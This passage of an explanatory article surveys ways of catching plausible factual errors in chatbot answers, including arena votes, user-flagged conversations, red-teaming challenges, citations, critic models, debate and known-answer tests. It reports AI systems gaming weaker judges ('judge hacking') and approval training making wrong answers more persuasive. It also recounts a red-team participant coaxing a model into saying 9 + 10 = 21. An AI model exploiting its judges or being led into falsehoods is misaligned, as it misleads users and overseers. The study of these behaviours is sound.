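*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be a recent case of the same mistake. The paper introduces an automatic test for research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a report. An AI examiner, Gemini 3 Pro, collected linked web pages and used them to write questions, each with a checklist of facts. It then compared two agents' reports, first against the checklist and then on qualities such as presentation and helpfulness.

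The examiner ranked six agents in the same order as public votes on LMSYS Search Arena, except for the last two. Voters put Claude Opus 4.1 fifth and Perplexity's Sonar Pro sixth, while the examiner put Perplexity's agent ahead. Gao and colleagues say the examiner was strict about invented numbers, which voters may have overlooked because Claude wrote better.

This is weak evidence. The two agents were only five points apart in the public ranking, so voters would be expected to prefer Claude about 50.7 per cent of the time. The rankings also came from different questions, because the examiner wrote its own and visitors to the public arena ask theirs. The examiner is also a language model and could have been wrong about some of the numbers. A better test would ask people to vote on reports whose numbers researchers had already checked.

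### Are voters learning?

If people get better at spotting errors as they gain experience with chatbots, public votes should become more reliable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found a change in voters that could be a sign of this.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena could choose either answer, call a tie, or vote that both were bad. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent overall, and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month when they compared votes on the same pair at different dates. The share rose for all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

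Neither harder questions nor a change in who was voting seems to explain the rise. The share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English questions, and by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, using an identifier based on their network address. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote.

Across the whole arena, including new models, 19.4 per cent of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. Yet the models had improved enough that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023. People seem to have raised their standards about as fast as the models improved.

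Chen and colleagues point out that the votes fit two explanations. Voters may have looked more closely and noticed more flaws, or they may have noticed the same flaws and become less willing to accept them. Only closer inspection would help to find plausible errors.

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5 per cent of the time, with no upward or downward trend. This counts somewhat against the first explanation, because voters who had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones would probably have chosen the stronger model more often. The evidence is indirect, because the increase in "both are bad" votes also changed which comparisons had a winner.

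The public data contain no questions or answers, so nobody can check whether the rejected answers contained factual errors. A visitor might have rejected both answers because they were dull or because both models refused to help. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell whether voters are checking answers more closely or applying higher standards. If people were learning to find plausible errors, later voters would reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

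The data also end in August 2024. Voters have since had two more years of practice, but they have been judging better models, whose remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### What users flag

A flag is more specific than a vote because the user is reporting that something is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI removes identifying details from these conversations and measures how often a new model makes factual errors in the same situations.

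OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published eleven days later, explains how the grading works for that model. A second language model with web access looks for factual errors in each new answer. OpenAI then calculates the share of all claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim.

These rates can give very different impressions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3 per cent less often. The first figure probably means that 23 per cent fewer of its claims were wrong, since a literal 23 per cent increase in the share of correct claims would be impossible if more than about 81 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims were already correct.

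OpenAI says the gap arises because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer. The invented figures below show how this works, assuming each claim is equally likely to be wrong and errors are independent.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 20 | 25 |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 5% | 3.85% |
| Wrong claims per answer, on average | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Answers with at least one wrong claim | 64% | 63% |

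The newer model's claims are wrong 23 per cent less often, but a user still reads almost one wrong claim per answer. Each wrong claim now appears alongside about 24 correct ones, up from 19, so a user who checks one claim at random is less likely to pick a wrong one.

### Why flagged conversations are a special sample

A conversation enters OpenAI's set only if a user thinks an answer contains a factual error and reports it. The set will therefore include many errors like the figure for Poland's economy, which looked wrong to someone with a rough idea of the right number, but few like the advice about simvastatin, because the patient believes the answer.

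OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) gives an example of an error that a user might not flag. A user shares a solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks "look okay?" Both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant begin by saying yes. GPT-5.3 Instant then correctly rejects the user's answer, 3, but wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution. GPT-5.5 Instant finds the algebra mistake and gives the right answer, about 4.37. The user could disprove GPT-5.3 Instant's conclusion by drawing a graph, but someone who trusted it would have no reason to do so.

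The test can still find errors that users missed, because the grader checks every factual claim in the new model's answer. If a pharmacist flagged a wrong dose, the grader might also find a false statement about side effects in the new answer. The selection therefore affects which conversations OpenAI tests more than which claims it checks within them. Subjects on which users rarely notice errors will still be underrepresented.

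The grader looks for wrong claims, so it could miss omissions. It also uses the web, where it could have found pages that seemed to confirm bixonimania was real before the hoax became known. Because it is a language model, it may share some misconceptions with the model it grades.

Removing personal details might make correct statements look invented. OpenAI suspects this happened in a separate test of deceptive behaviour, where GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. The same could happen with flagged conversations if an answer relies on a detail that OpenAI has removed.

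### Why the two percentages do not measure noticeability

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which it chose by subject and which did not have to come from conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI reports that the model made 52.5 per cent fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on these questions, and 37.3 per cent fewer on especially challenging flagged conversations.

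These two figures don't show that errors users fail to notice are disappearing faster than errors they do notice. The same kind of automated grader produced both figures, and nobody asked users which errors they could see. The two sets also differ in subject, difficulty and how OpenAI chose them. The new model may have improved more in medicine, law and finance, or may search the web more often for such questions.

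A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain, so the set with the larger reduction can still have more errors. For example, with invented starting rates, a 52.5 per cent reduction from 20 per cent would leave a false-claim rate of 9.5 per cent, while a 37.3 per cent reduction from 5 per cent would leave a rate of about 3.1 per cent.

To measure how noticeable errors are, researchers would have to show them to users and count how many recognize each one. OpenAI's tests measure how often a model is wrong, not how often users notice.

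### What later system cards show

OpenAI has continued to use the flagged-conversation test on later models. The table shows the results that compare this test with the high-stakes questions. OpenAI's August report gives rounded reductions in "factual error rates" without specifying whether they refer to claims or answers.

| New model | Compared with | Reduction on flagged conversations | Reduction on high-stakes questions |
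|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Luna, like GPT-5.5 Instant, improved more on the high-stakes questions, but Sol improved by about the same amount on both sets. OpenAI tested Luna and Sol on the same day against the same predecessor, so if the difference between the sets reflected how noticeable the errors were, it should have appeared for Sol too.

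For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI checked whether the new model made any factual error and whether it repeated the specific error that the user had flagged. The July version of Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

This would be expected if developers mostly fixed the errors that users reported. A less worrying explanation is that the flagged errors are particular mistakes by earlier models, and a different model may avoid them and make others instead. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could have experts identify errors that users missed in the same old conversations, then count how often the new model repeats them. If it repeats the missed errors more often than the flagged ones, user reports probably influence which errors get fixed.

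OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model does not mention the test, but it is only a summary and deals mainly with cyberattacks and misaligned behaviour, so OpenAI may still use the test.

### Public challenges

In a public challenge, participants look for errors on purpose. The best-known example took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to the organizers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge: Transparency Report* (2024), 2,244 people tested eight language models. They could choose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do bad arithmetic or give false information about geography. Participants submitted their conversations, and human graders decided which attempts had succeeded.

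Bloomberg reported that one participant, a student named Kennedy Mays, got a model to output that 9 + 10 = 21. The model first agreed to treat the sum as an inside joke, and after several more messages it repeated the sum without qualification.

Mays knew that the answer was wrong, and any grader would too. But a participant trying to elicit false medical information and the person grading the attempt would both need to know enough to recognize it as false.

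Mays's result also shows how a determined person can lead a model into an error. A user who simply asked for 9 + 10 would almost certainly have got 19. Success rates in such a challenge therefore do not show how often wrong answers reach ordinary users who are not trying to cause errors, such as the patient who asks about simvastatin.

The organizers of a second exercise at DEF CON, in August 2024, set less specific tasks. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and could report flaws of their own choosing. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid participants who showed that the documentation needed more information about the model's purpose, capabilities or risks.

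An open-ended challenge can reveal problems the organizers had not thought of, because participants bring their own knowledge. A pharmacist at the second exercise could have tested drug interactions even if nobody had set that task. But the panel would have needed to judge her report. A challenge at a hacker conference also attracts many more people who know about computer security than about medicines.

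### Harms that users recognize better than experts

The public sometimes knows better than the experts. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) examined cases of this in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and argued that users can discover harmful behaviour without understanding how the system works.

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the tool that cropped large pictures for previews often seemed to show a white face and cut out a Black one. They tested this by posting tall pictures with a white person at one end and a Black person at the other, then swapping the positions. One widely shared test used photographs of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, and the preview showed McConnell both times. Twitter replied that it had tested the tool for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none. Its researchers later measured a small preference for white faces, and the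 company stopped most automatic cropping.

Twitter's engineers knew far more about the tool than its users did, but users posted a much wider range of pictures than any test set contained. People who were cropped out had a strong reason to notice. They could see the result at a glance, and anyone who doubted it could repeat the test in a minute.

Ordinary users are best placed to catch some factual errors in chatbot answers. A wheelchair user may know that the entrance a chatbot recommends has three steps, and a native speaker of a language with few speakers may notice that a translation is something no one would say. A panel of professors could miss both errors. To find such errors, developers need reports from people who use that entrance or speak that language, and there may be very few of them among a chatbot's millions of users.

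## Do warnings, sources or a second model help users catch errors?

Developers can try to help users who wouldn't recognize an error on their own by adding a warning, showing how uncertain the model is, linking to sources, or having a second model argue against the answer. In experiments, links to relevant sources and debates between two models have helped people reject wrong answers. Warnings have had mixed results. In the one experiment described here that displayed uncertainty scores, none of the displays helped.

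A warning, source or second model helps if it leads people to reject a larger share of wrong answers without rejecting a larger share of right ones. Both shares matter because someone who rejects every answer catches every error but gets no benefit from the chatbot.

How often users reject right answers matters more as chatbots improve. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and an aid leads users to reject 70 per cent of wrong answers instead of 50, and 20 per cent of right answers instead of 10. Users then catch two more errors but reject nine more right answers. That may be a good trade if rejecting an answer only means phoning a pharmacist, but not if it means stopping a medicine the patient needs.

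### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments with a simulated AI system. Participants imagined they were doctors and sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A label above each picture gave the AI's recommendation, which was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples.

In the second experiment, about half of the 198 participants first read a warning that AI systems can make biased or wrong recommendations. Afterwards, 93 per cent of them said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had not read the warning. They also rejected about 83 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 70 per cent in the other group. Both groups rejected only 1 to 2 per cent of the right recommendations.

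The third experiment used the same warning with 243 new participants, and most of the benefit disappeared. While the AI was on, warned participants rejected 68 per cent of its wrong recommendations and unwarned participants rejected 65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A third group sorted the same samples without AI and got 96 per cent of them right. The warning seemed to help more once the AI was off. Only participants who had not read the warning continued to make significantly more of the AI's mistakes than people who had never used the AI.

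People can know roughly how often a system is wrong without knowing which of its recommendations are wrong. In the first experiment, participants who had no information about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that 22 per cent of its recommendations were wrong. The true figure was 17 per cent, and the groups that had read an accuracy figure gave less accurate estimates. Yet the group without information followed more wrong recommendations than any other group.

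Anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see these errors, so the warning only had to make people look. A patient who looks more carefully at the answer about simvastatin will still not see the mistake. A warning could help him only by sending him to a pharmacist, but in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Warnings can also do harm on the second measure. In an experiment cited by Vicente and Matute, people trusted a fair model less when it came with a warning about bias.

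### Displayed uncertainty

Unlike a general warning, which is the same for every answer, an uncertainty score can be higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of displaying such scores. The 192 participants had degrees but did not have medical jobs. Each read eight answers to difficult medical questions, four right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web before deciding.

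One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. The percentages in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Display | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 17.3% |
| Score for the whole answer | 44.9% | 23.4% |
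| Score for each step | 48.1% | 18.0% |
| Highlighted words | 42.7% | 11.4% |

None of the displays led people to reject wrong answers more often. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. Perhaps highlighting a few words in red made the unmarked words look safe.

The scores for each step made participants less confident in their own final answers, yet these participants clicked on links and searched the web less than people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues think participants may have used the scores to judge the answer's reliability instead of looking for outside evidence.

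The scores may also have been too unreliable to help. They came from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and the researchers chose not to select answers with reliable scores, because models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. If wrong answers get scores as reassuring as right ones, the scores cannot help people tell them apart. Steyvers and colleagues found that people did better when the wording of an answer matched the model's own probability, so more reliable scores might help. Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers.

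### Links to sources

A link helps users catch an error only if they open it, read the page and see that the page does not support the answer. But people may trust an answer more just because it has links.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight questions each. Every question had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of the AI answers were right. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

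| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| With links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| With an explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| With an explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

When participants saw only the answer, they rejected more right answers than wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding links helped participants accept right answers and reject wrong ones, with or without an explanation. Explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. An explanation helped people catch an error only when it contradicted itself. For example, one answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

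Participants opened at least one link in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases where links were provided. Forty-five people wrote that they had gone against the AI when a source contradicted it, and another 29 had done so because there were no links. Links also made people more confident when the AI was wrong. For answers without an explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and more than two thirds of participants still accepted the error.

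All the links in this experiment were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, but users of an actual chatbot cannot count on that. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

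An answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations than its rival had about 33 per cent higher odds of winning, and the figure for irrelevant citations was about 31 per cent. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. This is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. The model that classified the citations may also have made mistakes. But the result fits the low click rate in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because people who don't open a link can't tell whether the page supports the claim or is irrelevant.

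Opening the link can be a very good way to test whether a source supports a claim. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that some models that search the web often answer from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. The citation did not support the claim in 6.4 per cent of answers based only on these extracts, compared with 2.3 per cent when the model cited a page it had opened.

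Bad citations were concentrated in outdated answers. On one set of questions, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers did not support the claim, compared with 6 of the 694 for current answers. A user who checked every citation correctly would therefore have had good reason to doubt most of the outdated answers and almost none of the current ones.

Checking citations takes a lot of patience. If 2.3 per cent of answers have a bad citation, a user has to check the links in about 43 answers to find one. Searching independently is not always safer. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online about false news made people more likely to believe it.

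### A second model as critic

The simplest way to use a second model is to ask it the same question. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI tool did not clearly help when the first chatbot was wrong. Two models may also make the same mistake.

In critique, the second model tries to point out flaws in the first model's answer. The patient can learn what to look up from a critique that cites the simvastatin leaflet or names a missing warning, as they could from another user's good error report.

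In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code and tested it partly on bugs that people had planted. The critic caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

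Invented bugs are a problem on the second measure because a critic asked for flaws will usually produce some, even if the answer is right. A programmer can run the code to see whether a bug is real, but a patient who reads an invented objection to correct advice may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

### The sandwich design

To test whether a critic or any other aid helps people who lack competence, researchers need to know the right answers when the participants do not. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) uses a design for this in which the model is "sandwiched" between non-experts, who know less than it does about the questions, and experts, who know more or are more reliable. The non-experts use the model and the aid to reach the best answers they can without help from the experts. The researchers then score these answers against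 the experts'.

For the simvastatin question, patients would read a chatbot's answer and a critique of it, then decide what to do, and pharmacists would grade their decisions. The researchers would compare these patients' score with that of patients who had no aid and with the model's own score. If the patients with the critique score higher than both, they are getting more out of the model than they would by ignoring it or believing everything it produces.

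In a study by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable model did better on multiple-choice questions than either they or the model did alone. Bean and colleagues ran a medical trial with a similar structure, but people using the models did far worse than the models alone. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question already contains the information the model needs, whereas Bean's participants had to decide which symptoms to mention.

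### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge only has to recognize which side has the better case. AI researchers proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges could not see. Debate helped the judges, and it helped more when the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments. But hiding the text gave the debaters an artificial kind of expertise, and later experiments without that advantage have had mixed results.

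Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade masks work compared with surgical ones. They chose 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether each claim was true, questioned one or two GPT-4o models over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The models could cite reference sources.

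The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, over 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning correct views. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser.

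In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used newer models and less familiar subjects. Their experiments involved 507 non-experts, and about half of the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thought supersonic passenger planes had never existed might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

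Participants chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. With a single adviser, the rate fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement after the debates was statistically significant, but it may exaggerate the benefit. With only two options, a group that starts below 50 per cent will tend to move towards 50 if some people change their answers at random. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, and in a group that size 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing.

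When Carro and colleagues combined participants' separate judgements into group votes, the groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Condorcet's result would predict this, since the debate had raised the average participant's accuracy from below one half to above it. Letting participants discuss the debate before giving their final answers did not improve accuracy further.

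### Can the second model mislead the judge?

The main objection to critique and debate is that a judge who cannot check the original answer may not be able to check the criticism either. A critic that wrongly attacks a correct answer could then do as much harm as a chatbot that gives a wrong one. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases.

Rahman and colleagues' results for single advisers support the objection. Only 49.3 per cent of participants who had been right stayed right when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, while 74.7 per cent of those who had been wrong changed their minds when it argued for the right one.

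Across all the sessions, participants rejected the adviser's wrong advice about 37 per cent of the time and right advice about 16 per cent of the time. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but wrong advice still greatly reduced their accuracy. About 61 per cent of the participants who received wrong advice had been right before hearing it. In another group, right advice raised accuracy from about 62 to 84 per cent. Over all the sessions, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

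In this study, an opposing model made people less likely to be misled. Those who started with little confidence were the easiest to mislead. Among those whose first answer was nevertheless right, 40.7 per cent switched to the wrong answer after talking to a single adviser, compared with 11.8 per cent after a debate. Users who ask one model to criticize another should therefore also let the first model reply, and pay most attention to points they can look up.

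In these experiments, the researchers made sure that one side of the debate defended the right answer, which may not happen in ordinary use. For example, a debate between "take both with water" and "take them twelve hours apart" would leave out the advice to stop simvastatin. The debaters in both studies were also general-purpose models following instructions, not models trained to win over these particular judges. Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval could make wrong answers more convincing, and training debaters to win might have the same effect. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models trained by debating before a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

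AI judges do not reliably solve the problem, though they would spare people the reading. When Carro and colleagues gave the debates to AI judges with no assigned prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outvoted judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

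## How can errors that users miss be found and counted?

Warnings, links and debates help some users reject some wrong answers, but many errors still look right to the person who asked. Finding these errors requires methods that don't depend on the user's judgement. Experts can grade answers, researchers can ask questions whose answers they already know, a program can look up references in a register, and a language model with web access can check individual claims.

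| Method | Main cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Many hours of scarce people's time | Whatever the expert does not know or overlooks |
| Questions with known answers | Writing and correcting the answer key | Anything outside the test, and most omissions |
| Register lookup | Almost nothing per reference | Misdescribed sources, false claims without a reference, omissions |
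| Automated grader with web access | Computing time, plus experts to test the grader | Omissions, claims with no traceable source, mistakes that websites repeat |

The easiest method is to check whether the items a chatbot names appear in a register. Churilov did this for package names, and a program can do the same for case citations and journal references. But this method finds only invented sources, so it would miss the wrong answer about simvastatin, which cites none.

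An automated grader can also check claims that have no reference. It usually splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, and decides whether the evidence supports it. *DEER* (2025), a test for AI-written research reports, checks claims that have a citation and claims whose support appears elsewhere in the report. It skips claims it classes as impossible to verify, so it would miss any false ones among them.

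Checking a claim only against its own citation is risky, because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a checker that searches more widely and looks for answers to follow-up questions in each document it finds. On claims from AI research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier checker that relies on short extracts.

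Omissions are harder for automated graders to catch, as they are for users. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that automated graders miss them in AI-written clinical notes. Giving the grader a list of what a good answer should contain helps, as it did in the NOHARM tests, but the grader may then check only the items on the list. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted hallucinations into medical answers and had a model grade the original and altered versions. Both versions got the same score if the hallucination did not affect any item on the list.

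### AA-Omniscience, a test with known answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a known-answer test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and other recognized sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models must answer without web access and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

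One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. A grading model counts 28.0 as incorrect, 25 as partially correct, and an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. Few people outside the industry could tell that 28.0 is wrong, so many of the errors on this test are probably plausible.

The test's best-known result is its "hallucination rate":

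hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a fully correct one, not how often it is wrong overall. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives a rate of 85.53 per cent for GPT-5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis gave its accuracy at that setting as 56 per cent, so 44 per cent of questions did not get a fully correct answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 85.53 per cent of those, or about 38 per cent of all questions.

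The current version, v1.1, came out in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, it has only 3,000 questions, because the company removed those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. The test's main score, now called the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

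The table includes two of the leading models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026, and two older results for comparison. Only some of each model's figures are published, but the rest can be calculated from the two formulas. The last column leaves out partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Incorrect as a share of correct and incorrect |
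|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (v1) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5, high (v1) | 56% | 38% | 6% | 86% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions in their versions of the test, but Haiku's hallucination rate is much lower because it usually abstained when it did not know. The last column is more useful to someone who has just received a definite answer. Haiku's definite answers were wrong more often than right, despite its low hallucination rate.

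Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, so it was wrong on at most 4 per cent of all questions. But it must have answered fewer than half correctly, since otherwise its net score would have been among the top three. A model that refused every question would have an even lower hallucination rate and, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have come fourth of the 36 models in the original ranking, with a score of zero.

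Models have improved a lot on this test. When it came out in November 2025, the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a newer version without the easy questions. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but removing those questions lowered most models' scores, so the change of version does not explain the improvement.

Even so, the test cannot show how often chatbots mislead their users. The questions are deliberately difficult, and a chatbot that can search the web may do better. The questions also have short, exact answers such as names, dates and numbers, so the test would not detect a missing warning about simvastatin. Results also varied by field in the original test, where Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

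Grading can also go wrong when the reference answer is right. The original instructions to the grading model require numbers to match to the last significant figure, yet they accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. They also count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program. Changing the grading model can also make the same test stricter or more lenient. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores in its wider set of tests after it upgraded its grading models in August.

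### How often experts and graders disagree

Most chatbot answers are longer than a single number, and experts often disagree about whether they are good enough. OpenAI's HealthBench test uses 5,000 health conversations and grades the replies against criteria that doctors wrote. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether a reply met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases, most of which had only two graders.

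Chance alone could produce much of this agreement. The doctors judged a criterion to be met 77 per cent of the time, and two doctors who did so at random would disagree in only about 35 per cent of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Disagreement is also common in other medical work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached the expected diagnosis for 75.3 per cent of breast biopsies, but for only 48 per cent of borderline ones.

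Removing unusually strict or lenient doctors would do little to reduce disagreement, because differences between individual doctors accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in grades. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Giving graders details such as which medicines a patient takes may therefore reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

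Automated graders can agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. In HealthBench, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55 to 75 per cent. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Two doctors' agreement with each other was 0.756. The doctors scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the final grades, which settled their disagreements, and the best automated grader scored 0.851. The grader's score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked it as the best of several on the same cases. But the final grades presumably drew on the doctors' own judgements, which would raise the doctors' scores too.

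Agreement between several automated graders is weaker evidence. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the grading criteria made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people. For some of its other tests, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers to reduce bias towards any one developer's models, but this does not protect against a mistake that all three judges make.

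Graders also have to decide how serious an error is. In a small check for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician rated the importance of 20 medical facts without seeing the ratings that two AI models had agreed on. The clinician gave 14 facts the same rating as the models, but rated four of the seven facts that the models had called critical one level lower.

### Estimating missed errors with planted ones

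Reviewers who find eight errors in a batch of answers may have missed many more. Researchers can estimate the total number of errors by hiding known errors among the answers and counting how many of those the reviewers catch.

Suppose researchers plant 50 errors. The reviewers catch 10 of them, or 20 per cent, and also find 8 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 8 are 20 per cent of the total:

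8 × 50/10 = 40 real errors

The reviewers would have missed 32 errors. Even if the method works perfectly, this estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 planted errors. The reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent, which would put the total between about 24 and 71 errors.

More seriously, planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. If reviewers are half as likely to catch a real error as a planted one, they catch only 10 per cent of real errors, and the estimate doubles to 80. The deliberately wrong advice about heartburn in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, for instance, was easy to reject. Anyone who planted errors like that to test readers would greatly underestimate how many real errors they miss.

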